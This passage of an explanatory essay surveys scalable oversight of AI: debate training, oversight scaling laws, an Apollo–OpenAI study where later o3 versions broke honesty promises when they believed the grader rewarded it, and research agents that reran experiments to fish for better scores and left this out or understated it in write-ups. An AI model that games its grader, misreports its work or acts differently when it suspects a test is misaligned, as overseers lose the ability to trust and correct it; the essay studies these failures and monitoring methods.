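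Those experiments used debate to judge finished answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used it to train a model, as the method's inventors had intended. The model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged its solutions. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. When a copy of the model acted as critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

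The best accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model on the true answers. The critic therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the possible improvement. The two-point gain matters less than the stability, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. But the method needed careful adjustment. In early trials, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length, and the researchers had to limit its critiques to 150 words or fewer.

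These studies all use modest differences in ability between the judge and the model. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how the chance of successful oversight changes as the difference grows. They measured how well models of different strength supervised one another in four games, and expressed the differences in Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. At a gap of 400 points, the weaker chess player would expect to score about one point in every eleven games. At that gap, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three games, which involved spotting a liar, finding hidden flaws in code and stopping a simulated AI from escaping.

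The 51.7% is only slightly above the 50% that a judge could get by guessing between the two sides. The estimates come from simplified games with models that are now old, so the exact numbers matter less than the finding that success fell as the gap widened. Some plans rely on a chain in which each trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, but every link has to hold. If each of five links holds 90% of the time, the whole chain holds only 59% of the time.

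### Is checking easier than generating?

Much of the optimism about scalable oversight depends on an argument that Leike made in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* in 2022. He called the idea that evaluation is easier than generation "a very general principle". The Jacobian counterexample, for instance, was easier to check than to find. Leike said the principle applied to alignment research too, which would let people hand much of that research to AI systems and check the results. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he made the more cautious claim that the principle holds "for a lot of tasks that we care about".

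Proposed crystals are already an exception, because they take far longer to test than to generate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research contains many tasks that are more troublesome, because they have no clear test and human judgement on them is systematically wrong. One example is deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more powerful one. Irving, who co-invented debate, co-wrote the paper.

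Their main reply to the argument concerns what training does to the errors that remain. Suppose that 70 of a model's 100 outputs are sound, 25 contain errors that reviewers notice, and 5 contain errors that they miss. If training removes everything the reviewers reject, 75 outputs are left:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs with an error | 30% | 7% |
| Share of those errors that reviewers catch | 83% | 0% |

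The model has improved a great deal, and people would be right to prefer it for most purposes. But reviewers no longer find errors in its work, so someone who measures quality by the number of errors they find would conclude that it makes none. Training can also make hidden errors more common on tasks too hard for the model to do well, because an answer with a hidden error still earns a reward.

Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems' mistakes may not resemble the human ones that reviewers know how to spot, and that papers by copies of one model are likely to share errors. Ten such papers supporting the safety of a new model could all depend on one false assumption. Debate and task-splitting don't yet have a good way to combine such evidence. The paper argues about future systems rather than measuring them, but it has some support from the false ordering in GNoME's crystals, which training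 on DFT results could not remove.

Whether checking is easier therefore depends on the task, and Leike's principle is weakest when the checker has to judge the output by how convincing it seems. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) describes how a reader who finds an error in an AI agent's proof-like argument often can't tell whether it is an ordinary mistake or a result of training the model to appear correct.

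### Evidence that training can teach models to please the grader

A model that seeks high scores behaves identically to one that seeks to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to distinguish them by changing what a model believes about its grader.

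The researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. If the model acts only on its developers' wishes, the first copy should break the promise less often than the second. If it follows the grader, the first copy should break it more often.

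They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run designed to improve its abilities.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader would reward, even when its written reasoning mentioned the conflict. Later versions also tended to follow the grader over users or developers on neutral matters of coding style more than earlier ones did, though the trend varied between tests.

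When the researchers applied the method to models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, it identified the right target each time. The results show that training for ability can make a model more responsive to its grader's wishes. They do not establish that o3 is dishonest or how often released models behave this way, because the versions tested had received no safety training, most of the tests involved coding, and the false documents may have changed the models in other ways.

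### AI research that experts have graded

In two recent studies, AI agents carried out whole research projects and people who knew the subject examined the results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test by the research group Epoch AI, which gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for running more slowly. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

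The write-ups by Fable 5 and Sol both suggested success, but the models had rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only briefly, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented existing ideas as new. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored higher, but by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably seen in training and did not credit. Epoch's staff had to check every result themselves, which removed much of the benefit of delegating the research.

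Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and $3,000 each for use of the model. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, inadequate tests and presented the failures as findings. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

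Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results. The agents gave up attractive claims that their data didn't support, the opposite of what Epoch's staff saw. There are too few projects to tell which behaviour is more typical, so a reader can't assume that an agent's write-up is either honest or inflated. The work of newer models still needs checking. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on real tasks from Epoch's own work.

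The agents' AI reviewer raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and it rejected the papers in all fifteen rounds of revision. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. Only a test that included good papers could settle whether models can judge research better than they can do it.

The human graders in both studies also had the advantage of already knowing a good answer, which someone had spent months finding. Supervisors of more capable systems will lack that advantage.

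### What the materials cases can teach

Several methods for checking crystals also work well for AI agents. A company whose agents make 10,000 changes to its software each month can have experts examine a few hundred at random and estimate how many of the 10,000 are faulty. The experts should choose the sample after the work is finished, so that the agents can't take more care over the changes that will be examined.

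Faults that affect a whole class of outputs are also worth looking for. Once Epoch's staff had noticed the repeated experiments, they could search every other project for near-identical runs, as chemists could search GNoME's list for pairs of similar metals. An automated monitor that flags suspicious actions is a filter, and its developer can measure how many planted bad actions it misses and how many ordinary ones it flags.

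Sorting claims by the strength of their evidence also helps. "The agent fixed the bug" could mean that the agent reported a fix, that the program passed its tests, that an engineer read the change, or that the program then ran for a month without the fault. The first is the weakest claim, because it rests only on the agent's word.

The parallel fails in ways that make AI systems harder to supervise. A model can behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a crystal has the same structure whoever examines it. Højmark and colleagues used invented documents partly because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may suspect a trap and respond to that. A model also adapts when a developer trains it on the results of an audit. It learns what that auditor rewards, which makes the next audit by the same person weaker evidence. Developers can reduce this problem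 by keeping some auditors' verdicts out of training.

Chemists can also settle questions by experiment eventually. The A-Lab dispute lasted two years, but both sides could return to the same powders, and persuasive writing can't change how an experiment turns out. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can safely give a powerful AI system the chance to do serious harm to see whether it would. Researchers have to test something safer and judge how much the result implies. In most sciences, later experiments correct bad judgements, but a mistaken judgement that an AI system is safe could do great damage before anyone discovers the mistake.

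The third difference is how much harm a single failure can do. If 1% of a list of crystals is wrong, a chemist loses some furnace time, but if even 0.001% of an agent's actions are harmful, one of them might delete a hospital's records. Average error rates are therefore a poor guide, and random audits can't easily detect failures this rare. By the rule of three, showing that harmful actions happen less than once in 100,000 would take about 300,000 checks without finding one. Engels and colleagues note that US regulators set a similar limit for aircraft, fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours of flight. Supervisors have to combine random audits with measures that limit the damage, such as requiring approval for actions that can't be undone.

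### Are narrow generators safer?

One response is to prefer systems that do one thing and produce output that people or programs can test. A crystal generator like GNoME returns a list of structures. It can't send email, run commands or argue with its reader, and its output has no effect until a chemist decides to make one of the structures. Its developers can also be fairly sure that it has no beliefs about its grader. This approach suits much of science, since Bisht and colleagues observe that AI has done best on clearly stated problems whose limits people set in advance.

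Narrow systems can still produce far more than people can check, as GNoME and AlphaMissense did. A narrow design limits what a system can do by itself, but not how wrong its output can be or how people use it. In 2022, researchers at a small drug company reversed a molecule generator's safety setting as an experiment. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000 molecules it predicted would be highly toxic, including known nerve agents.

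Narrow systems are also much less capable. General models produced the Jacobian counterexample and OpenAI's October proofs, and few mathematicians would want to wait for a specialised system to do the same. A reasonable compromise is to cut off a general model's internet access and accept only output in a form that a reliable program can check. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark required proofs in Lean, so a persuasive but false argument could not succeed. A Lean check covers only the proof, though, not what the model did on the computer while looking for it, so the limits on access matter as much as the checker.

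The compromise doesn't work for every question people want AI to answer. Nobody knows how to write "this model will be safe to release" as a statement that Lean could check, and breaking it into smaller questions leaves some that still depend on judgement. For those, people can use critiques, debate and audits, which have so far modestly improved human judgement on questions whose answers researchers already knew.
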